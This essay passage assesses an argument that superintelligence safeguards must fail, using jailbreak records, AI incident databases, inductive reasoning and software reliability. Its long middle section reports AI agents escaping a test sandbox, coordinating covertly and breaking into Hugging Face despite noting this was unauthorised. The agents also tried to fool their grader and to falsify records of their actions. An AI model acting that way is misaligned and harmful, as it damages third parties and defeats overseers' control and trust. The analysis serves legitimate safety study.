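In total, two of the 34 defences withstood attack. The sample is not entirely fair, because these were research prototypes and the 2018 paper left out defences with a mathematical proof (such proofs typically cover only very small changes to the input). Still, the record is much worse than cryptography's. The inventors had mostly tested their defences against existing attacks, whereas Carlini and the others designed new ones for each defence, as a real opponent would.

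Commercial models have stronger protection, but testers get through it too. The AI Security Institute, which has studied more than 30 advanced systems, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. A universal jailbreak works for a whole range of forbidden requests. However, the effort needed to find one had risen sharply. For requests about biological weapons, the institute's experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

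Such gains may not last. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Once someone has automated an attack, the hours of expert work it used to require no longer protect a system much.

Newer models do refuse more often. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5 percent of jailbreak attempts related to hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement helps less against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice attempts are not independent, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps making them.

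Step 2 is therefore closer to the truth for AI models than for computer systems in general, because skilled testers have nearly always found a way past a model's safeguards when they looked for one. Most of these testers were trying to make a model misbehave. A superintelligence's safeguards would also have to withstand the superintelligence itself, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026. Closing an account stops a person who needs the model's help, but it would not stop a model that was trying to escape.

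## What the record of AI accidents shows

Step 3 of the argument, that AI systems have always failed at times, is true, and hardly anyone disputes it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also see an exponential trend in AI failures, and predict that failures will become more frequent and more severe in proportion to what AI can do. If they are right, today's accidents are early in a trend that could end in catastrophe, so the trend matters more to the argument than the fact that AI fails.

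### The 2016 list

Their evidence is a timeline of 16 failures between 1959 and 2016. It starts with the General Problem Solver, an early program that could not solve real-world problems. Later entries include a Soviet warning system that reported a non-existent nuclear attack in 1983, and the trading software behind the "flash crash" of 2010. The six entries for 2016 range from a fatal crash in a self-driving car to a Go program that lost a game. (The program, AlphaGo, won the match four games to one.)

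Yampolskiy and Spellchecker used three rules to choose the entries. They included only failures of the intelligence a system was meant to have, left out hacking and other deliberate causes, and listed only the first occurrence of each kind of failure. Because of the last rule, the list cannot measure how often each kind of failure happens. If a thousand more self-driving cars had fatal crashes, the list would still have one entry for them. It measures how quickly new kinds of failure appear, which depends partly on how many new kinds of product companies launch.

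Ten of the 16 failures date from 2015 or 2016, and without them there would be no exponential trend. AI was spreading quickly in those years, so the surge may be partly real. But it may also partly reflect memory, because recent failures are the easiest to recall and, according to the paper's acknowledgments, Yampolskiy's Facebook and Twitter contacts supplied examples.

The list also doesn't show that failures were getting more severe. The false nuclear alarm, one of the oldest entries, could have led to the most deaths. One entry for 2016 is about video-game characters that designed superweapons, which existed only in the game.

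Yampolskiy repeated the claim in 2020, in Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*. By then the list had 20 entries, but the latest were still from 2016. If the trend had been exponential, the years from 2017 to 2019 should have had more failures than any earlier years.

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, collected newer cases using a very broad definition of failure. They acknowledge that Chinese software that censors social media has exactly its intended effect, but they include it because many Western observers would consider the consequences harmful. With a definition this broad, a list of failures can be almost as long as its compiler wants. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker acknowledge that their own list could grow "almost infinitely" depending on what counts as a failure.

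### What the incident databases count

Two public databases now collect cases more systematically. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts reports of AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm, and human editors decide which reports qualify. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the database's total for 2025 at 362 incidents, up from 233 in 2024. The annual total had stayed under 100 until 2022.

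The other database is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its software scans the news in many languages and classifies the stories. This finds far more cases, with a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026.

So the forecast was right that the number of recorded incidents would rise, but that number also depends on how hard people look for them. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 109 entries between February and April 2026. Some described recent events, but much of the work went into finding older ones that the editors had missed, for example by searching Balkan news sources. In the next three months, according to Atherton, the database added 148 entries. More searching could produce this increase of more than a third without any change in how often AI fails. Our World in Data's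 *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that the totals for past years keep changing too.

The OECD's monitor has a different problem, which is that it counts both incidents and "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not. In July 2026 the hazards included an open letter from economists about job losses, a German arms company's latest fundraising, and plans to test a white traffic light for self-driving cars in Rome.

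Of 16 consecutive entries from that month, six were hazards. Most of the other ten involved people doing harm with AI that worked as intended, such as a gang that imitated American diplomats to sell fake visas. The 2016 list left out deliberate misuse, so a rise in such cases doesn't confirm its forecast about AI systems failing by themselves.

The OECD also points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. This is little reassurance, because the share would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices. We can't test the forecast about severity with either database's total, because an embarrassing chatbot reply and a death each count as one incident.

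### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

Whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous to use depends on the amount of harm per use, and use has grown enormously. More than a billion people now use AI, and HaystackID's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* puts adoption at 88 percent of surveyed firms.

The number of recorded AI accidents can rise even as the risk to each user falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people use AI in a certain year and it harms one in 100,000 of them, which makes 1,000 cases. Journalists report one case in ten, so a database records 100. A few years later a billion people use AI, and it harms one in 200,000 of them, which makes 5,000 cases. AI is now a bigger story, so journalists report one case in five and the database records 1,000, ten times as many as before, even though the risk to each user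 has halved.

Changes in reporting can also hide a rise in harm. If journalists had lost interest and reported only one case in 50, the database would have recorded 100 cases again, even though AI was harming five times as many people as before.

The failure rate per user is the right figure for deciding whether to use a product, but the total number of failures matters more for the risk of catastrophe, because each serious failure may be another chance of an irreversible one. In the example, the rate per user halved, but there were still five times as many cases. Growth in use explains much of the rise in incidents, but that doesn't make the rise harmless.

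### Driverless taxis

For most AI systems nobody knows the rate of harm, because nobody records how much people use them. Driverless taxis are an exception, since their operators know how many miles they have driven and US regulators require them to report crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers the miles that the company Waymo's taxis had driven with nobody at the wheel by January 2025. It found that the taxis had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

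The researchers work for Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the result. Their figures for human drivers come from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so they had to estimate how many were missing. The taxis drove in a few cities with mild winters and mostly kept off motorways, so the study provides little evidence about snow or high speeds. It also covers too few miles to show whether the taxis cause fewer deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so even human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million miles.

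Waymo's taxis have crashed, which fits Yampolskiy's rule that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. The number of crashes will probably grow as the company adds cars, and this would look like a worsening record in an incident database. Yet on the available evidence, replacing human drivers with these taxis prevents injuries. But a crash harms only the few people nearby, so a good safety record per mile may be a poor guide to the safety of a superintelligence, which could harm everyone in a single failure.

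### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most important addition to the record since 2016 came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, using a computer. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in, and outside investigators published their own, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October, METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of Anthropic's models.

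The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or one another, but they could install software from a shared server called Artifactory, which had its own internet connection.

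Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a folder name on Artifactory. Other agents found it and replied in the same way. Wijk and colleagues report that by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments because the results would help the others, even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks.

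Most of this effort went into cheating. Within hours the agents had found a way to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grading program would also check how they had obtained each flag. So they looked for ways to fool the grader, and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not raise their scores.

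On 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them. The next day agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's servers, which let them read confidential files and then run commands. About 700 agents joined the attack. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of the system to administrator access to several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied private test data. Agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorised, but they carried on.

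OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board again, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Engineers found that agents had gained administrator access to it, took the server offline and blocked the known weaknesses. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the following day.

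Hugging Face discovered the break-in through its own monitoring, which uses AI to detect suspicious activity, and cut off the intruders' access on 13 July. It announced the attack three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), still not knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders only after 19 July, when agents attacking its research computers set off an alarm. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced some of these credentials after the break-in.

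The damage was limited. The intruders reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and data. It closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. It shut down the research model and rebuilt the systems that agents had taken over.

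Some uncertainty remains about what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could investigate. There were far too many records for them to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. Some of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them about the agents' behaviour. They were also not asked to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

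### Does the break-in confirm the forecast?

Yampolskiy thinks the break-in confirms a different forecast, which he says he published in 2012, that AI would escape any confinement. On The Great Simplification on 1 September, he called it evidence that "our predictions were spot on". He was more worried about what else AI systems might be doing unnoticed. He said the agents had been working around their constraints for four months, but OpenAI's timeline shows about ten weeks between the first note on Artifactory and the alarm on 19 July. Even ten weeks is a long time for a company to misunderstand what its own agents are doing, which gives his worry some support.

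However, the forecast was that *any* confinement would fail, and this sandbox was weak. Every agent could write to the same internet-connected server, and OpenAI resumed testing two days after learning that agents had taken over the server. The escape shows that capable agents will exploit a gap without anyone telling them to, but not that they could escape a much better sandbox.

The break-in adds something new to the record, because nothing on the 2016 list resembles hundreds of agents organising themselves to attack an outside company. The closest entry is a program from 1982 that was supposed to make discoveries and found a way to cheat instead, but it acted alone. Most entries describe systems that were not good enough at their jobs, such as software that misidentified people in photographs. Developers can hope to fix failures of that kind by making AI more capable. But the agents at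 OpenAI were extremely capable, and they used their abilities for something nobody had asked them to do. More capable agents could do more harm in the same way.

Safeguards might have prevented much of this. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the settings it uses for ChatGPT can reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But developers also need to test what their models can do without safeguards, and this attack happened during such a test.

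In the break-in, two companies lost control of parts of their systems to a large group of capable agents, and both regained it, so the event does not add an unrecoverable failure to the record. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, by contrast, expect people to get only one chance with an artificial general intelligence. OpenAI calls the event a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators does too, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and adds that it might be the last one.

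The recovery also depended partly on luck. Early on 12 July, before Hugging Face had cut off access, many agents stopped running, including all the main coordinators Wijk and colleagues had identified. The investigators do not know why. Agents had also been learning to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained small tests of the technique. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated grader. Agents trying to hide from people would have been harder to find and remove.

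## What past failures can tell us about a system not yet built

Step 4 uses the three records to draw a conclusion about the safeguards on a superintelligence. Philosophers call this induction by enumeration: every A so far has been B, so the next A will be B too. People reason this way when they trust the next loaf from a baker whose bread has always been good. Some inductions of this form are very reliable and others are worthless, so the form alone cannot justify step 4.

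### One record, two predictions

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how confident we should be in such an inference. Suppose something has happened in s out of n cases, and beforehand we knew only that it could happen or not. Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that it happens in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2). To derive the rule, he treated every possible underlying frequency, from never to always, as equally likely at first, then gave more weight to the frequencies that fit the observations better. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the thing happened and one in which it did not. The rule gives one half when there are no observations, and it never gives exactly zero or one, however long the record.

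If engineers examine 100 complex systems and find faults in all of them, the rule gives a probability of 101/102, or about 99 percent, that the next system has a fault.

Now suppose that none of the same 100 systems caused a catastrophe. With s = 0, the rule gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1 percent, that the next system will cause one.

The two results are compatible, because a system can have faults without destroying anything. But someone who uses the first result to support step 4 needs a reason not to use the second against step 6. Yampolskiy could offer a good one, which is that most of those systems could not have caused a catastrophe however badly they failed. A faulty payroll program, for example, only pays people the wrong amount. We can therefore infer little from their harmlessness about a system that is able to kill everyone.

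But this reply depends on a difference between the old systems and the new one, and other differences may matter too. If developers trained the new system instead of writing it, or proved parts of it correct, the faults in the old systems may also be weaker evidence about the new one.

The rule's estimate also depends on what counts as one case. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses a variant of Laplace's rule to estimate the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction, given that none has so far. Under this variant, the probability after n harmless cases is 0.5/(n + 1). The paper's estimates range from 0.6 percent, which corresponds to about 81 past cases, to 6.3 percent, which corresponds to about seven. Someone who counts nuclear weapons as a single invention will get a higher estimate than someone who counts each type of bomb separately, even if they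 agree about everything that happened.

### What survivors can observe

If an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which discusses fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, points out that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate risks from past frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the chance of any catastrophe that would leave no observers, such as a large enough asteroid impact. If they are right, the 1 percent above is too low.

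Philosophers disagree about this. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the historical record is biased in this way. One reason to doubt the bias is that even survivors can treat their survival as evidence of safety. Someone who has survived 100 rounds of Russian roulette, spinning the cylinder before each shot, could not have observed any other outcome. But with one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving that long is about one in 83 million, so the player should strongly suspect that the gun was empty.

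The dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids. We know what payroll programs and chess computers could do, so we don't need to infer from humanity's survival that they could not have killed everyone. Only extinction would have left no observers, so people would have noticed an AI accident that killed ten million, and there has not been one.

### The reference class problem

Laplace's rule assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones. A reference class is the group of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one, and the nineteenth-century logician John Venn saw that everything belongs to many such groups. A fifty-year-old man with lung disease belongs to the class of fifty-year-olds and the class of lung patients, which have different death rates. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable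 statistics exist. An insurer can often do this. But no superintelligence exists yet, so that class has no statistics, and any wider class includes things that may differ from a superintelligence in ways that matter.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every main interpretation of probability has its own version of the reference class problem, including the one that treats a figure such as 99 percent as a personal degree of belief and not a frequency. Someone who bases a belief on evidence still has to decide which past cases are relevant. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* is more hopeful about people who make a great many predictions at once, since statistical tools can reduce their overall error. But these tools cannot settle an individual case, such as that of the first superintelligence.

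Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there is no usable reference class for extinction caused by AI. They compare it with extinction caused by an asteroid, which nobody has observed either. Astronomers can estimate that risk because they have records of thousands of small impacts and a physical model that relates the size of asteroids to how often they hit the Earth. Nobody has a similar model that relates small AI accidents to large ones.

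Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median experienced forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to using alarming estimates in policy, but their objection applies equally to reassuring ones.

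Freitas-Groff thinks reference classes are still worth comparing, despite the complaint that this turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps choosing the class that suits it. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which class someone has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

### Bismuth and wax

Knowing what makes an induction reliable helps us judge which classes are plausible. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences: some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all bismuth does; and some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all wax does. They have the same form, but chemists safely rely on the first after measuring a few samples, while the second could easily be wrong.

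Norton explains the difference by chemistry. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He argues that all induction depends on such facts about its particular subject, and that no universal formula can replace them. We can make an induction safer by learning more about what makes the cases alike.

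Laplace knew his formula had limits. He used it to calculate, from 5,000 years of sunrises, odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident.

If Norton is right, adding more bugs to the list does little to support step 4. Its defenders need a reason to expect the new system to be like the old ones. People make mistakes, and complexity makes the mistakes harder to notice, which is a fairly good reason to expect faults. This would apply to a superintelligence whether people or less capable AI systems wrote it, since those systems make mistakes too. It also explains exceptions such as seL4, whose developers used a proof to catch their mistakes.

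Step 6 needs a different reason, because the old systems did not cause catastrophes. The usual reason is that a superintelligence would be powerful and hard to stop. That may well be true, but it is a claim about superintelligence that a list of software bugs does not support.

Some philosophers think Norton gives facts too large a role. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects that the main controversies about induction are about norms, meaning what standards people should apply and what they are trying to achieve. Two people could likewise agree on every fact about a planned superintelligence and still disagree about how much evidence of safety its developers should have to produce before they switch it on.

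### What a superintelligence might resemble

If a superintelligence is like a hand-written program, it will probably have many faults, most of them harmless, and programmers will be able to trace a failure to a particular line and fix it. But today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, so there is usually no faulty line to find.

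Trained neural networks are a closer match, provided developers keep building AI as they do now. These systems handle most ordinary requests well, sometimes fail on unusual ones in ways nobody expected, and have safeguards that skilled testers nearly always get past. Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the chance that an AI system would kill eight billion people by extrapolating from the harm such systems had done so far. His highest estimate was about 0.1 percent, but he calls the fit "tenuous and poor". Today's systems are also much less capable than a superintelligence would be, and that capability is the main reason to fear one.

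Aircraft controls, railway signals and other safety-critical systems support a more optimistic prediction. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, although that figure excluded software faults. It also gives American telephone switches as an example of complex software that worked extremely well. The switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990.

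Such cases show that complex software does not have to fail often. But engineers established the switches' reliability by running very many copies of them. And a superintelligence would be as reliable only if its makers worked to similar standards, and OpenAI's response to the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in does not suggest that they do.

The most alarming predictions come from comparing a superintelligence with human beings. Freitas-Groff collected estimates of the share of species that die out when a much more capable one arrives, as many large animals did soon after humans reached their territory. The estimates run from zero to 67 percent, with a weighted average of about 7 percent. He writes that the more we rely on humans' effect on other animals as evidence, the more we should worry about AI.

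Across all his classes, he puts the chance that artificial general intelligence causes human extinction by 2070 at between one in 10,000 and one in six. He also estimates that such an AI would control between 5 and 60 percent of humanity's current resources, so he expects the risk of permanent disempowerment to be higher than that of extinction. These figures are rough and depend on many judgement calls, as he says, but most of the classes do not support a better than even chance of extinction, let alone 99 percent.

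People wiped out other species because the human brain worked well and they wanted the animals' meat or land, not because the brain malfunctioned. So the comparison with humans, which gives the most reason to fear a superintelligence, does not come from any of the three records in Yampolskiy's argument.

### Whether the system works against its makers

Systems under attack are another possible reference class, and they have the worst record of all when the attacker is skilled and determined. That record applies to a superintelligence only if something would be attacking the safeguards.

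Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 percent in 2023, thinks the comparison with computer security is mostly misleading. (Alignment means giving an AI the aims its developers want.) He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, who holds that alignment requires a "security mindset", a habit of looking for every way a system could break.

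Pope's main point is that a security measure faces opponents who adapt, while a method for training AI does not. If a security measure blocks 99 percent of new attacks, attackers will concentrate on the other 1 percent, and soon it will block almost none. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to improve its score. If a training method produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time, gradient descent does not adapt to make the method fail next time.

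He also thinks machine learning is too strange for intuitions from other kinds of engineering to be much use. For example, developers can often swap parts of a neural network without changing what it does, but doing the same to a rocket would wreck it.

Pope accepts that users attack AI models after release, but he points out that ChatGPT was not an attacker, because it was not trying to jailbreak itself. He also doesn't think a safe AI must behave well no matter what anyone does to it. Enough pain or hunger could make any person act badly, but we still trust people, partly because they try to avoid such situations. An AI with good values could similarly try to avoid inputs that would corrupt it.

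A reader replied that Pope had left out the AI's intelligence. The reader thought computer security differs from ordinary software engineering in whether the system "is thinking back". Some alignment methods may work only because today's AI is not thinking about them, and could stop working once it does.

Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be reasoning against its developers, and that with such a system "you'd be in an adversarial position where security mindset is appropriate", but he denied that training itself is an opponent. In his original essay he conceded more, writing that an approach strong enough to withstand every level of hostile intelligence is "probably impossible". He thinks developers should avoid creating a hostile intelligence at all.

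Pope and Yampolskiy largely agree that developers could not rely on safeguards to contain a hostile superintelligence. They disagree about how likely developers are to create one. Pope's critic thinks that most choices of training data and scoring rule would produce a misaligned AI, so developers need the security mindset when they make those choices, before a hostile AI exists. Pope thinks good values are much easier to produce. The history of burglary and hacking can't settle this, because it involves attackers whom the defenders did not create.

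The evidence has become less favourable to Pope since 2023. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and tried to fool their grader without a hostile user telling them to. As far as anyone knows, they did not want to harm humanity, but developers can no longer assume that only outsiders will work against their safeguards. Even the 99 percent success rate in Pope's example would leave a 1 percent chance of a misaligned AI, which is a very large risk if the AI is a superintelligence.

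### What a clean record could show

Suppose instead that an AI system had run for years without a serious failure. Statisticians could then apply the rule of three: after t hours without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/t per hour.

The rule follows from a simple model in which failures occur at random at a constant rate λ. The chance of no failure in t hours is then e^(−λt), which is about 5 percent when λt = 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/t, a test of t hours would produce at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

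If a system runs for a thousand hours, or about six weeks, without a failure, that shows only that its failure rate is probably below three per thousand hours. To show that the rate is below one per billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli did similar calculations for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli note that such equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more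 than ten copies.

It might seem that programmers could do better by fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which researchers removed a program's bugs one at a time. The chance of failure on each input was 98 percent after the first fix and less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for the flight after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to show itself. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

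Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so programmers remove them first and are left with those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input. If a system receives one input a month, and testers can try one every tenth of a second, they could complete the required testing in about 16 days. An emergency shutdown mechanism might qualify, but a superintelligence in general use would not.

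Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a method closer to Laplace's. If we start with no idea of a system's failure rate, then after t hours without a failure there is an even chance that the next t hours will also pass without one. For example, a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting a second year. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably run for a million hours without failing must have believed this almost as strongly before the test.

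A developer's past successes are not strong evidence that its next system will be reliable either. Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule of succession to a development method that has always produced extremely reliable software. After five successes in five projects, the probability that the sixth succeeds is 6/7, leaving a 14 percent chance that it does not. They consider even this optimistic, because the next project may not be similar enough to the earlier ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. The reference class problem is therefore as much an obstacle to proving a new system safe as to proving it dangerous.

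Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can cheaply run a million copies of their product at once. If a million copies of a model ran for three years without causing a catastrophe, the rule of three would put the rate below one per million copy-years. But if a million copies kept running, that rate would still allow one catastrophe a year. Testing many copies is a good way to show that each copy is safe for its own user, but it is much less useful when a failure of any copy could kill everyone, unless far fewer copies run after the test than during it.

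These calculations hold only if the test resembles later use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. A capable AI system may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Changes to the system are another problem, and AI companies replace their models every few months. A repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule this out by testing is another long run without failures.

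Safety engineers have long accepted these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also states that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

The limits of testing do not make a system unsafe. Airliner software may be as reliable as it needs to be even though no practical test could prove it. These results support a weaker conclusion than Yampolskiy's: nobody can show by testing alone that a superintelligence is safe enough.

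Littlewood and Strigini suggest that knowing how a system works can give additional confidence in it. This confidence can come from a simple design, small changes to a design that has already worked well, or a mathematical proof. In 1993 they thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but wrote that there were no examples yet. The seL4 kernel is now a good candidate, though a large neural network is neither small nor well understood.

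## From an ordinary bug to a catastrophe

Even if step 4 is right and the safeguards on a superintelligence will fail at some time, it doesn't follow that they will fail catastrophically. Every driver makes mistakes, for example, but most drivers never kill anyone.

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy said that people have managed to make every large language model do something its developers didn't intend. Fridman objected that unintended behaviour is very different from behaviour that hurts billions of people, and called the step from one to the other "a big leap".

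To defend that step, Yampolskiy needs to know how often the safeguards will fail and what share of the failures will be catastrophic, and he can't get either figure from lists of bugs and breaches.

### The two missing quantities in one formula

Let f(t) be the failure rate at time t, in failures per year, and let q(t) be the share of failures at that time that are catastrophic. The probability of a catastrophe by time T is then

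P(catastrophe by T) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ f(t) q(t) dt)

Multiplying f by q gives the hazard rate, which is the chance per year of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The integral adds up this hazard until time T. The exponential turns the total into the chance of no catastrophe in that period, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of a catastrophe. The formula assumes that the outcomes of successive failures are independent, given f and q.

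If a system fails ten times a year and one failure in 1,000 is catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 percent a year. A system that fails once a century on average, but always catastrophically, has the same chance. After a hundred years, an incident database could have about 1,000 entries for the first system and would probably have one or none for the second, so the number of entries is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is.

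Engineers can reduce f, for instance by adding redundant parts, and they can reduce q by making it possible to recover from a failure.

### How often faults matter in ordinary software

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of nine of the company's large software products, estimating how often each fault would cause a problem for a customer. Littlewood and Strigini's figure, that about a third of the faults would each cause one error in 5,000 years of running, comes from his data. Well over half would each appear less than once in a thousand years. Only about 2 percent would appear as often as once every five years, but they caused more than half of all the failures.

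If a fault appears once in 5,000 years of running on a single machine, and 10,000 customers use the program, it will affect one of them about every six months. If an AI company runs a million copies of a model, such a fault will appear about every two days. Such frequent faults matter little unless a single failure can harm everyone.

Adams concluded that once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer should leave most newly found faults alone until they caused trouble, because a fix can itself do damage. *Zero-Defect Software* (Mills, 1993) cites earlier work by Adams for the estimate that at least 15 percent of fixes introduce a new fault. At exactly 15 percent, programmers would need only about 118 fixes to remove 100 faults. But Mills also describes a compiler that more than 50 programmers worked on for over two years and never released because they could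 not debug it.

Adams measured how often faults cause problems, not how bad the problems are, so his results are mainly evidence about f. A fault that causes a problem once in 5,000 years could still kill someone.

IBM's Cleanroom method, in which programmers check their code by mathematical reasoning before anyone runs it, provides a little evidence about severity. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) describes an early project that used the method for about half of a product's functions. That half contained a quarter of the errors and caused less than 10 percent of the severe failures, so an error there was less than a third as likely to lead to a severe failure as an error in the rest. This is one project, reported by people who were promoting the method, and "severe" meant severe for a software customer. But it suggests that q depends partly on how people build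 a system, and that careful work can reduce both f and q.

### Three accidents and what limited them

Between 1985 and 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, traced some of the overdoses to a timing fault. If an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly enough, the machine could fire a powerful beam while the equipment that normally weakened it was out of position.

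An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but there it only blew fuses, because separate hardware blocked the beam when the settings were wrong. The manufacturer had left this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

The harm from the Therac-25 was limited mostly because each machine could injure only the person on its treatment table, and hospitals had only 11 of them. The manufacturer at first denied that an overdose was possible. The overdoses ended only after staff at a Texas hospital worked out how to reproduce one and regulators made the company change the machine. In the meantime, a different software fault caused another fatal overdose.

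The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 affected far more people. CrowdStrike, a computer security company, sent its customers an update that made its software look for a 21st input value when there were only 20. The software read memory it should not have read, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had been in the software for months, but no earlier update had triggered it. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

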